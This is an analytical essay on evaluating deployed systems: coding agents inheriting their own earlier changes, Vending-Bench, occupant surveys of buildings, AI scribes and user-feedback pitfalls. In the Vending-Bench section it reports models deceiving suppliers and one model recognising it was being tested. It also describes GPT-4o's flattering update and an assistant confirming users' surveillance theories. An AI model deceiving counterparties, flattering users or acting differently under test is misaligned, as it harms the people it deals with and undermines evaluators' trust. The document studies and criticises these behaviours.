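Researchers cannot form a holdout group for some systems. A small firm with one office and one shared set of accounts has no separate group to hold out, and researchers cannot stop half the population from using an AI system that is open to anyone online. They can still randomly encourage some people to use the system, or pay volunteers to stop using it for a few months. But the volunteers will tend to be people who can manage without it, as METR found when it asked developers to give up AI for half their tasks.

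## Tests in which an agent inherits its own earlier work

Researchers can test how a coding agent's earlier work affects its later performance by giving it the same task in two copies of a project, one maintained by people and one maintained by the agent. This is possible because software can be copied exactly. An engineer who repairs the controls of a badly built office cannot try the same repair on a well-built copy with the same staff and weather. If the agent does worse in the copy it maintained, by more than chance would explain, its own earlier work must be the cause. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't measure this effect because they start every task from code that human developers wrote.

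### Building two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose called SWE-Maintain. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three maintenance tasks, or events, that the project's developers carried out, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The events keep their original order. Most are small, with the developers' own patch typically changing 17 lines in one file.

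For each event, the agent receives a short written instruction, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. The developers had written suitable tests for 192 of the 300 events, and the researchers wrote the rest from the instructions.

A sequence of old tasks can contain conflicts that have nothing to do with the agent. If developers added a feature in March and removed it in June, a test from March would fail in June however good the work was. Pan and colleagues therefore certified each episode before giving it to an agent:

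1. They checked that each event's new tests failed before the developers' patch and passed after it.
2. They replayed the three patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that event and all earlier ones.
3. They kept the episode only if every test passed, apart from tests of behaviour that a later patch changed on purpose.

If an earlier test fails during the experiment, the fault must therefore lie in the agent's changes.

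Each agent then attempted the second and third events twice. In the "Developer-History" setting, it started from code that contained the developers' patches for the earlier events. In the "Agent-History" setting, it started from code that contained its own changes. Every event began in a new session, so the agent inherited the code but no memory of writing it. Let $Y_i^A$ be 1 if the agent succeeds at event $i$ from its own history and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_i^D$ be the same for the developers' history. The cost of inheriting its own work is the average paired difference:

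$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^A - Y_i^D\right)$$

If an agent solves six of ten events starting from the developers' code and five of the same ten starting from its own, the difference is −0.1, or −10 percentage points. Comparing the same events removes differences in difficulty, but an agent can still succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by luck. The first event of each episode provides a check, because both settings start it from identical code. On these events the Agent-History runs scored 1.8 percentage points higher, so chance did not put them at a disadvantage.

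### A fault the agent copied from itself

One project, python_unidiff, is a library for reading files that list the changes between two versions of a text. The first event required a function that reads such a list from a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, here running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines. This discarded the line-ending characters, and the hidden tests failed.

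In the second event, the agent had to let the library's main class accept strings as well. It passed when it started from the developers' code, where it wrapped the string. When it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting it had written earlier and failed, leaving the fault in two places.

### Where the loss came from

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 paired events. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the agent's own history and the developers', with 95% intervals.

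| Code the agent inherited from itself | Events | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to 5.5) |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to 1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

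All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when the code contained their own earlier changes. The average gap grew from 4.0 points at the second event to 7.2 at the third, when the code contained two of the agent's changes instead of one.

Part of the 14-point gap follows from how the test works. If the inherited code already fails an earlier test, the agent can succeed only by repairing a fault it hasn't been told about, and it can't see the test that would reveal that fault. Agents managed this in 1.9% of such events. A company that reruns its old tests after every change and shows the agent the results would probably catch many of these faults when they first appear.

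The 5.6-point gap does not have this problem because it counts only the new task. Code with inherited failures still accounted for 5.1 of those points (1,349 / 1,996 × 7.6).

Some inherited failures might not matter to a user. In 26% of cases, the tests used a name or a way of calling a function that the agent's code did not provide. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding event. But agents' success rate on new tasks was also 4.4 points lower when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

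Pan and colleagues conclude that the main problem the agents leave behind is failing tests, not code that is harder to work on. They also say that for code that passes earlier tests, the results rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. This holds for the stricter measure in the last column, but the interval for the new task alone extends to −3.8, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. The two measures differ because agents that solved the new task broke earlier behaviour less often in their own code, by 3.8 points (2.7 + 1.1).

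The code that passed earlier tests also came from easier episodes. When agents worked from the developers' code, they met the stricter standard in 54.3% of the events where their own code had passed, compared with 23.7% of those where it had failed. The reassuring result therefore applies to code that agents wrote for tasks within their ability. Code that is both wrong and badly organised falls into the failing group, where the experiment cannot separate the two problems.

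Code can also pass two rounds of tests and still cause failures later. In parse_crontab, a project that reads schedules, the first event required making the library work with Python 3. The developers defined the names it needed once for the whole module, but the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this event and the next. Later code relied on the module-wide names, so at the third event the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests for a reason unrelated to that event's task.

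### A loss even when the tests pass

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of this kind of problem with a two-step design called CodeThread. They took tasks from existing benchmarks, each based on a real issue in a software project, and deleted the contents of certain functions. An agent rewrote the functions from a description. An agent using the same model then tackled the original issue twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the developers' originals. The researchers kept a case only if the rewritten functions passed the existing tests and had not already resolved the issue.

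Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They could compare the models on only 406 tasks (the sum of the counts for each task type), because the rewritten functions had to meet the conditions for all four models.

Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks need longer changes across several files, but the largest of 16 differences usually overstates the typical effect. GPT-5's success rate dropped 12.5 points on another benchmark, a difference of two tasks out of the 16 shared tasks left there. Averaged over all models and shared tasks, the drop was about 5.5 points, almost the same as the overall 5.6 in SWE-Maintain.

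To look for a cause, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other. Software engineers often judge how easy code will be to maintain by its length, its nesting or the number of paths through it. None of these measures of the first agent's code predicted which version would lead to success.

A change in how a function handled bad input was a better predictor. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes an empty value. When the functions differed in this way, the odds that only the version with human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). An AI judge identified these differences, and a manual check of 50 of its classifications confirmed 48.

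This may explain some of the loss, but it leaves most of it unexplained. In cases where only the human version succeeded and the agent's functions behaved or were written differently, the judge attributed 21% of the failures to that difference and 74% to something else.

### Why the two studies disagree

CodeThread found a loss even though it used only agent code that passed the existing tests, while SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss from such code. A drop of 5.5 points lies outside SWE-Maintain's intervals for code that passes earlier tests, so chance alone probably does not explain the disagreement.

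The amount of agent-written code may explain part of it. CodeThread's agents rewrote whole functions that mattered to the next issue. SWE-Maintain's agents made small changes to human-written projects, and 55 of the 200 later events were independent of the earlier ones. A function in use for years may also handle special cases that no test covers. In CodeThread, another AI model wrote the description of each missing function, and if the description left out a special case, the agent had little chance of restoring it. Some of CodeThread's loss may therefore come from incomplete instructions.

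The quality of the tests also affects where each study finds the harm from inherited code. If a test covers missing settings, the function that substitutes an empty value for them fails, and SWE-Maintain records an inherited failure. If no test covers them, the code passes in both studies, and the difference may cause trouble only during the next task. The two studies may have observed the same problem, code that does not behave as later work requires, in projects whose tests caught different amounts of it. This would also explain why structural measures predicted so little in both. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when passing code would hinder the next task. However, they had only 36 such cases, so they could easily have missed a real link.

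The models differed too. GLM 4.7 had large drops in CodeThread, while GPT-5 was close to zero on three of the four benchmarks. Running the same models through both designs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) uses a similar design but measures different outcomes. It has agents re-implement a project's historical changes and compares how fast indicators of technical debt (the extra work that shortcuts in code create later) grow from release to release. Faster growth would be hard to interpret if these indicators do not predict whether later tasks succeed.

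### Starting from an empty folder

In SWE-Maintain and CodeThread, people had chosen the overall structure of each project. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program for the first checkpoint and then has to extend it.

In one problem, the agent must write a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later. The instructions describe only what the program must do, and the agent sees examples but no tests.

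No agent completed any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. These tests include those from earlier checkpoints, so one early fault can make every later checkpoint fail. When only each checkpoint's new tests counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. They give each function $f$ a mass:

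$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Here $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%.

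Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the same function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Average erosion was 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those projects were not attempts at the same problems, and a single saved change in one of them may be much smaller than a checkpoint. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a difference in the level of erosion than of a difference in its speed.

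The benchmark also has no version in which the agent continues from a person's solution. Later checkpoints may be harder in themselves, so without that version nobody can tell how much of the failure comes from the agent's own earlier decisions.

Telling agents to avoid wasteful code made their code tidier from the start, but erosion still grew in most cases. With these instructions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instructions may have diverted effort from correctness. A developer who used erosion as a surrogate outcome for later success would have chosen the version that failed more often.

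### Why the trial with human developers found no difference

In Borg and colleagues' trial, developers took about as long to extend code written with an AI assistant as to extend other code. This need not conflict with the 5.6-point loss, because the two studies measured different things. The closest measure in SWE-Maintain is the effort an agent spent when it succeeded from both histories. In those cases, agents used a median of only 3% more tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) when they worked from their own history, with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more. Inherited code affected agents' success rate far more than the number of tokens they used when they succeeded.

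Borg and colleagues' trial was also too small to detect such a loss. Even if all 151 participants had worked in the second phase, in two equal groups with success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those rates would have extended about 16 percentage points in each direction.

The inherited code also had a different history. In the trial, developers worked with the assistant and could correct its suggestions before passing the program on. SWE-Maintain passed on whatever the agent left, including code that failed its tests. Two-thirds of the later events started from such code, and those events accounted for most of the loss.

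None of these studies tested how well people can extend code that an agent wrote without supervision. Patel and colleagues considered testing this but judged that they could not recruit enough developers. The weak results for complexity therefore apply only to agents. A person may find a 240-line function harder to read than ten short ones, even if an agent does not, so the rise in complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found in open-source projects could still burden the people who maintain them.

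### Longer histories and stronger models

A simple calculation shows how the cost might change as models improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at each event with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs an inherited failure. From the developers' code, its chance of leaving everything working is $p$. From its own code, the chance at the $n$th event is $p^n$. At the second event, the gap is

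$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This gap is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it reaches 25 points, and falls to 9 points at $p = 0.9$. An agent that rarely succeeds can lose only a few points, so the gap can grow at first as models improve. SWE-Maintain's results show this pattern. GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash when starting from the developers' code, but its average loss on the stricter measure was larger, at 17 points against 11.

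Under these assumptions, even a good agent with $p = 0.9$ would have everything still working after 20 events only 12% of the time. The real decline is probably slower because successes cluster in easier projects. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, did best over whole episodes. Using GPT-5.6-Luna, it solved 52% of first events and kept all three events working in 24% of episodes, compared with the 14% the formula predicts. Agents that could see old tests fail would also repair some faults, which would slow the decline further.

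The longest sequence in these studies has eight checkpoints, while an agent that maintains a company's software may make thousands of changes. None of the three sets of results includes a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model. Stronger models will probably leave fewer failing tests, but only a new paired test can measure how much inheriting their own earlier work still lowers their performance.

### A simulated year in business

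Longer histories are easier to study in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but the agent inherits the results of hundreds of earlier ones. Every model tested had some runs that went wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and agents rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

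Andon Labs, which developed the original test, also made the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five or six runs. The table combines the company's leaderboard with the results in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

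| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The margins are wide, about $1,100 either way for GPT-6 Astra and $2,100 for Claude Opus 5, so small differences in rank mean little. The best models no longer break down as the early ones did. According to Andon Labs, they tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. They still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best result, though this is not a score that a person has achieved.

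A good balance can also hide conduct that would cause trouble later. In the September tests, all three new models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A real supplier might discover this months later and refuse further orders or sue. In a simulation, the agent faces such consequences only if the designers programmed them. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, recognised this one.

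Tests that use real businesses avoid some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete for real profits. One business, Santa Picked Up, is listed with four sales and a $177 loss. Real customers and suppliers can respond in ways no designer anticipated, but researchers cannot give two agents the same customers in the same week.

A simulation can be restarted, so it could use the same paired design as SWE-Maintain. After six simulated months, a tester could give an agent either the business it had built or one that a skilled person had run for the same period, including the stock, debts and supplier agreements in each case. The difference in profit over the next six months would measure how much the agent's earlier decisions had cost. The test would still not capture the effect of declining supervision, such as a manager who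 checks every order in January but has stopped by June, because the agent in Vending-Bench 2 works without human supervision from the first day.

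## What occupants and users report

Researchers can interview the people who use a real building or AI system, but an agent in a simulated business has no real colleagues or customers. People who spend every day with a system notice things that meters and test scores don't measure, though they can also be wrong about what the system does for them.

### The occupant questionnaire

The Probe team surveyed occupants with a questionnaire from Building Use Studies (BUS), a British research firm. BUS had written a twelve-page version in the 1980s for a study of office environments. *The Probe Occupant Surveys and Their Implications* (Leaman and Bordass, 1999) describes the much shorter form used in Probe, which has 49 items in twelve groups on two pages of tick boxes. The items cover comfort, health, furniture, space, people's control over their surroundings and how quickly managers respond to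 complaints. Occupants rate most items from 1 to 7.

A score of 4.6 for summer temperature means little on its own, so BUS compares it with a benchmark, usually drawn from the 50 buildings it surveyed most recently. BUS updates its benchmarks every year and keeps separate ones for several countries and building types. An owner can use them to see how an office compares with others today, but they can mislead someone who follows one building for years. If the benchmark rises from 4.3 to 4.8 while the office stays at 4.6, the office drops from above average to below average even though its occupants are as satisfied as before.

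The questionnaire also asks how the building affects people's productivity. *Productivity in Buildings* acknowledges that this is the first question a researcher might want to remove on methodological grounds. Respondents can only guess, because an accountant, for example, cannot repeat the same year's work in a different building for comparison. But managers care a great deal about productivity, and the article says there is no known practical alternative.

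Other answers need no such comparison, and they reveal problems that an energy meter would have missed. In some of the buildings that Bordass and Leaman surveyed, automatic windows opened and let in draughts, noise, traffic fumes and insects, and nobody could override them. One occupant said that the computer was supposed to know best but, "unlike me, it does not sit in the draught it causes". Elsewhere, staff who wanted to change the lighting outside the normal routine had to phone a help desk that closed at five.

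### Forgiveness at Woodhouse Medical Centre

Occupants sometimes rate a building as a whole more highly than its parts. BUS measures this with an index that it calls forgiveness:

$$\text{forgiveness} = \frac{\text{score for overall comfort}}{\text{mean of six comfort scores}}$$

Forgiveness is the overall comfort score divided by the average of six other scores, which cover temperature and air in summer and in winter, lighting, and noise. If occupants give these six 4.0, 4.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.0, the average is 4.5. If they rate overall comfort at 5.2, forgiveness is 5.2 / 4.5 = 1.16. A value above 1 means that people rate their overall comfort higher than they rate the particular conditions on average.

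Woodhouse Medical Centre, a small building for doctors and dentists, had high forgiveness. The architects Brenda and Robert Vale had given it thick insulation and very simple controls, and it used less energy for heating, lighting and other building services than any other building in the first Probe series. But it was poorly ventilated and got too warm in summer. Someone had varnished over the small background vents, nobody could reach the roof windows, and one practice had installed air conditioning. Occupants still rated overall comfort significantly above the national benchmark.

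Bordass and Leaman suggest that the occupants forgave the building because it was obvious how it worked. A dentist who felt hot could open a window and notice the difference at once. Other studies have found that people tolerate more when they can make simple adjustments. But Woodhouse is weak evidence for this explanation. Its occupants did not understand the mechanical ventilation system, which had stood unused for years. Few permanent staff worked there, and the client was a doctor who already knew the architects' work, and someone who has chosen a building may forgive it more readily than an employee who was sent there.

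The index cannot separate these explanations. Anything that makes people comfortable but falls outside the six scores, such as privacy or a helpful manager, will raise it. Occupants of Tanfield House were even more comfortable than those at Woodhouse, although few sat near a window. Bordass and Leaman credit an imaginative design and managers who dealt quickly with complaints. Tanfield was also among the highest energy users per square metre, so a designer could not have inferred either building's energy use from its comfort score.

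### Whom to ask, and when

Air can be stale without making people less satisfied. *Measured and perceived indoor environmental conditions* (Gupta and Howard, 2020) compared two offices. In the mechanically ventilated office, carbon dioxide rarely rose above 1,200 parts per million. In the naturally ventilated one, it exceeded 2,000 on 12% of working days in the heating seasons. Occupants' overall satisfaction was similar in both. Finding this required both monitors and a survey, because the satisfaction ratings didn't reflect the difference in carbon dioxide.

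The choice of respondents also affects the result. In the Probe series' naturally ventilated educational buildings, visitors who spent only an hour or two in a room were significantly happier than the permanent staff. A survey handed out at the entrance would have made the buildings look better than they were for staff. Occupants with pro-environmental beliefs tend to be more forgiving of poor conditions, so a survey of a green office partly measures those beliefs.

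The timing of a survey also affects the answers. People who fill in a questionnaire in February have to remember how hot they were in July. In the first month, people are still reacting to the building's novelty and to faults the builder has not yet fixed. After five years, those who most disliked the noise may have found other jobs, so the average rating can rise even if the noise is just as bad.

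### Doctors who felt they had saved time

Doctors who use AI note-taking tools face the same difficulty as office workers who rate their own productivity. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) studied 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to use such a tool. About 90 days after they started, the hospital asked how the tool had affected their documentation time, and 252 answered. The researchers compared the answers with logs of active time in the records system from the 12 weeks before adoption and 12 weeks after an initial settling-in period.

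Of those who answered, 86.5% said that the tool had reduced their documentation time. The logs also showed a decrease, from an average of 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. But doctors' answers were only weakly related to how much time they had each saved. According to the fitted model, a doctor whose time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 42.5% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes an hour.

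The 95% intervals for those two chances overlap (24 to 38% and 29 to 56%), so a modest link remains possible. Nearly everyone chose one of three answers, which leaves little variation for the measured savings to explain. Adler-Milstein and colleagues also suggest that doctors may feel they have saved time because they no longer have to remember every detail of a conversation. If so, the answers may be good evidence of mental relief but a poor measure of time saved.

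If a hospital tries to recover the cost by asking the doctors who report the largest savings to see more patients, it may choose some who have no spare time and take away the relief they felt. Doctors who had been slow at documentation before adoption made most of the measured gains.

The logs also do not show how much time the tool itself saved, because the study had no control group. Among adopters, documentation time per scheduled hour was about half a minute lower for each additional 10% of visits with the tool. Doctors used it in 58.7% of visits on average, which would correspond to about 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes saved. By this rough extrapolation, the rest may have other causes. Also, fewer than a fifth of eligible doctors adopted the tool.

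*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a similar mismatch in another medical group. Measured note-writing time fell by 13.6 minutes a day on average, or 68 minutes over a five-day week, while most providers reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different activities, and the measured one includes only frequent users. Lobentanzer compares the San Francisco result with METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down.

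### A version of ChatGPT that users liked

If a developer trains a model on users' approval, users' misleading impressions can change the product. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published five days later, described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

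OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

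Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. In OpenAI's A/B test, which compared ratings and usage, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent a long time talking to the model felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. The release process included no test for flattery. OpenAI decided that users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

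The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated. The mistake was to treat their approval as a proxy for being well served. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but a longer test of whether users liked the update would not necessarily have helped, because someone who enjoys flattery in the first week may still enjoy it after three months.

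The testers' unease was also only an impression, and a company cannot cancel every release that feels slightly wrong. But the company could have used the unease to design a direct test, such as showing both versions a hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding flattery tests to its release process. It said problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' judgement more weight, add an early trial phase for volunteers, announce even subtle updates and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Both accounts appeared within nine days of the first release, too early to tell whether these measures worked.

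### High ratings for conversations that mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show this directly, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

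Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed users' elaborate theories that they were under surveillance. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At the study's rate for distorted beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential.

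These rates depend on an AI judge, whose rating was within one level of a person's in over 95% of test cases. But the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as close to "severe". Also, when the judge has only one side of a quarrel, that is not always enough to tell whether the user's partner is manipulative.

To learn how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They then looked at conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened.

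| Kind of distortion | Rating when the conversation had the potential for it | Rating when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The study compared different conversations and did not ask the same people twice, so the last column does not show users changing their minds later. The low ratings also result partly from the definitions, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted judgements and actions. A user who writes "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant drafted is unlikely to rate the conversation highly.

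The result for beliefs is more troubling, because people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still thought it was true and had no reason to complain. Their approval is not evidence that the advice was sound. User ratings could similarly miss the cumulative harms that Li, Jiang and Liu describe.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 with such potential and 500 complaints about simple errors. If a better model reduces those complaints to 200, the 30 conversations rise from 3% of the sample to 4.3%, even though their number stays the same. Sharma and colleagues list such a change in who leaves ratings among several explanations they cannot separate.

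They also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among them. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not favor such answers as strongly as users' ratings suggested users did, but it also did little to prevent them.

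### Collecting reports over time

A thumbs-down does not record what went wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more informative method. People affected by a particular AI system describe specific bad experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the AI system, or an outside body such as a regulator.

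Their approach is based partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single patient with an inflamed heart muscle proves little about a vaccine, but officials investigate if such reports become more frequent than the normal rate would predict. Similarly, an AI note-taking tool might make mistakes whenever a patient has to take a medicine on a schedule. Each doctor would correct an occasional mistake and forget it, but a hospital that collected the notes and corrections could find the pattern.

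The GPT-4o update shows why user reports are useful and why social media is an unreliable way to collect them. Users posted examples within days, including some in which the model encouraged people to stop taking medication. The flattery affected almost everyone and made entertaining posts. Dai and colleagues point out that a fault that affects a small group, or makes a dull story, would attract much less attention. They know of no public reporting system like the one they propose that is in mainstream use for AI.

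Selection bias remains when reports are aggregated. If 1% of users meet a fault and a tenth of them report it, the administrator receives one report per 1,000 users, the same number as if 0.2% met the fault and half reported it. If a news story encourages more people to report, the increase can therefore look like a worsening fault. Reports are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is, so an unusual cluster should prompt a check of a random sample of cases. Slow harms are even harder to detect through reports, because a person has to notice the harm and connect it with the system before reporting it.

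### Why workers may meet more failures than a benchmark suggests

Workers who complain that an AI tool fails more often than its test scores imply may be right, and Gans (2026) gives a theoretical reason in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. "Jagged intelligence" means that a model answers one question well and fails at another that looks similar.

Gans compares the tool to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can do reliably. Between pylons the tool has to extrapolate, and long spans are more dangerous than short ones. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. Weighted by distance, the average is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox.

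In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the AI knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average density of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6, which gives

$$\text{average over gaps: } \frac{1}{6\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{average over tasks: } \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

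The user's expected error is twice the error calculated by weighting every gap equally. If a better model doubles λ, both errors halve, but the user's is still twice as large. Headline scores can therefore improve while users continue to encounter surprising failures.

The doubling applies only to a benchmark that gives short and long gaps equal weight. If testers draw a random sample from workers' own tasks, their average already reflects what workers experience. Gans also assumes tasks are spread evenly along the line. In practice, workers learn to avoid some tasks that go badly, and developers may improve performance most on common tasks. Both changes would reduce the failures workers encounter.

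A company can test whether its workers' complaints about an AI tool are accurate. Suppose the tool fails 6% of benchmark tasks, but workers say it fails much more often in use. The company could record every task for a month and have someone check a random sample. A failure rate of 12% in the sample would support the workers, while a rate of 6% would suggest that they remember failures better than successes.

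### When a report is evidence of an outcome

When the outcome is an experience, a report from the person who had it is direct evidence. An office that feels too hot to its occupants is uncomfortable whatever the thermometer reads, and doctors are the best source on whether paperwork tires them. A report is also good evidence of an event that the person saw and someone else can check, such as an AI agent paying the same invoice twice on 3 March.

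A user's report is only an impression when it depends on something the user could not observe. For example, a doctor estimating how much time a tool saved cannot observe how long the same notes would have taken without it. Similarly, a user needs information from outside the conversation to judge whether advice was sound. Surveying more people does not solve this problem, because they may all lack the same information. Impressions still matter because they affect whether people keep using the tool, but an evaluator should record them as satisfaction and measure time or accuracy separately.

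Even direct reports of experience can mislead if the evaluator asks only the people who stayed. Suppose 100 employees start using an assistant, 40 give it up within a year, and 54 of the remaining 60 (90%) say they are satisfied. Among the original 100, satisfaction could be anywhere from 54%, if none of those who left were satisfied, to 94%, if all of them were. The evaluator can narrow that range only by asking the people who left.

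## Monitoring in operation, and who pays for it

Tracing people who stopped using an AI assistant costs money, as does reading a building's meters for a year and finding out why the readings are high. Surveys of building practice suggest that cost is a smaller obstacle to this work than having nobody responsible for paying for it.

### Why so few architects go back

*Post-occupancy evaluation in architecture* (Hay, Samuel and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with British architects about POE and cites two surveys from 2015. In the surveys, 3% of practices regularly evaluated their housing projects. Only 9% of chartered practices offered POE to clients, and none earned any revenue from it. These figures probably miss some informal work that many practices would not call POE. One architect, for example, took the whole office to a finished building, talked to its users and compared the notes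 with projects still being designed.

Researchers have been more active. *Post-occupancy evaluation* (Li, Froese and Brager, 2018) identified 146 evaluation projects in publications from 2010 to 2017. It recommends moving the work from academia into industry, and from single studies to continuing ones.

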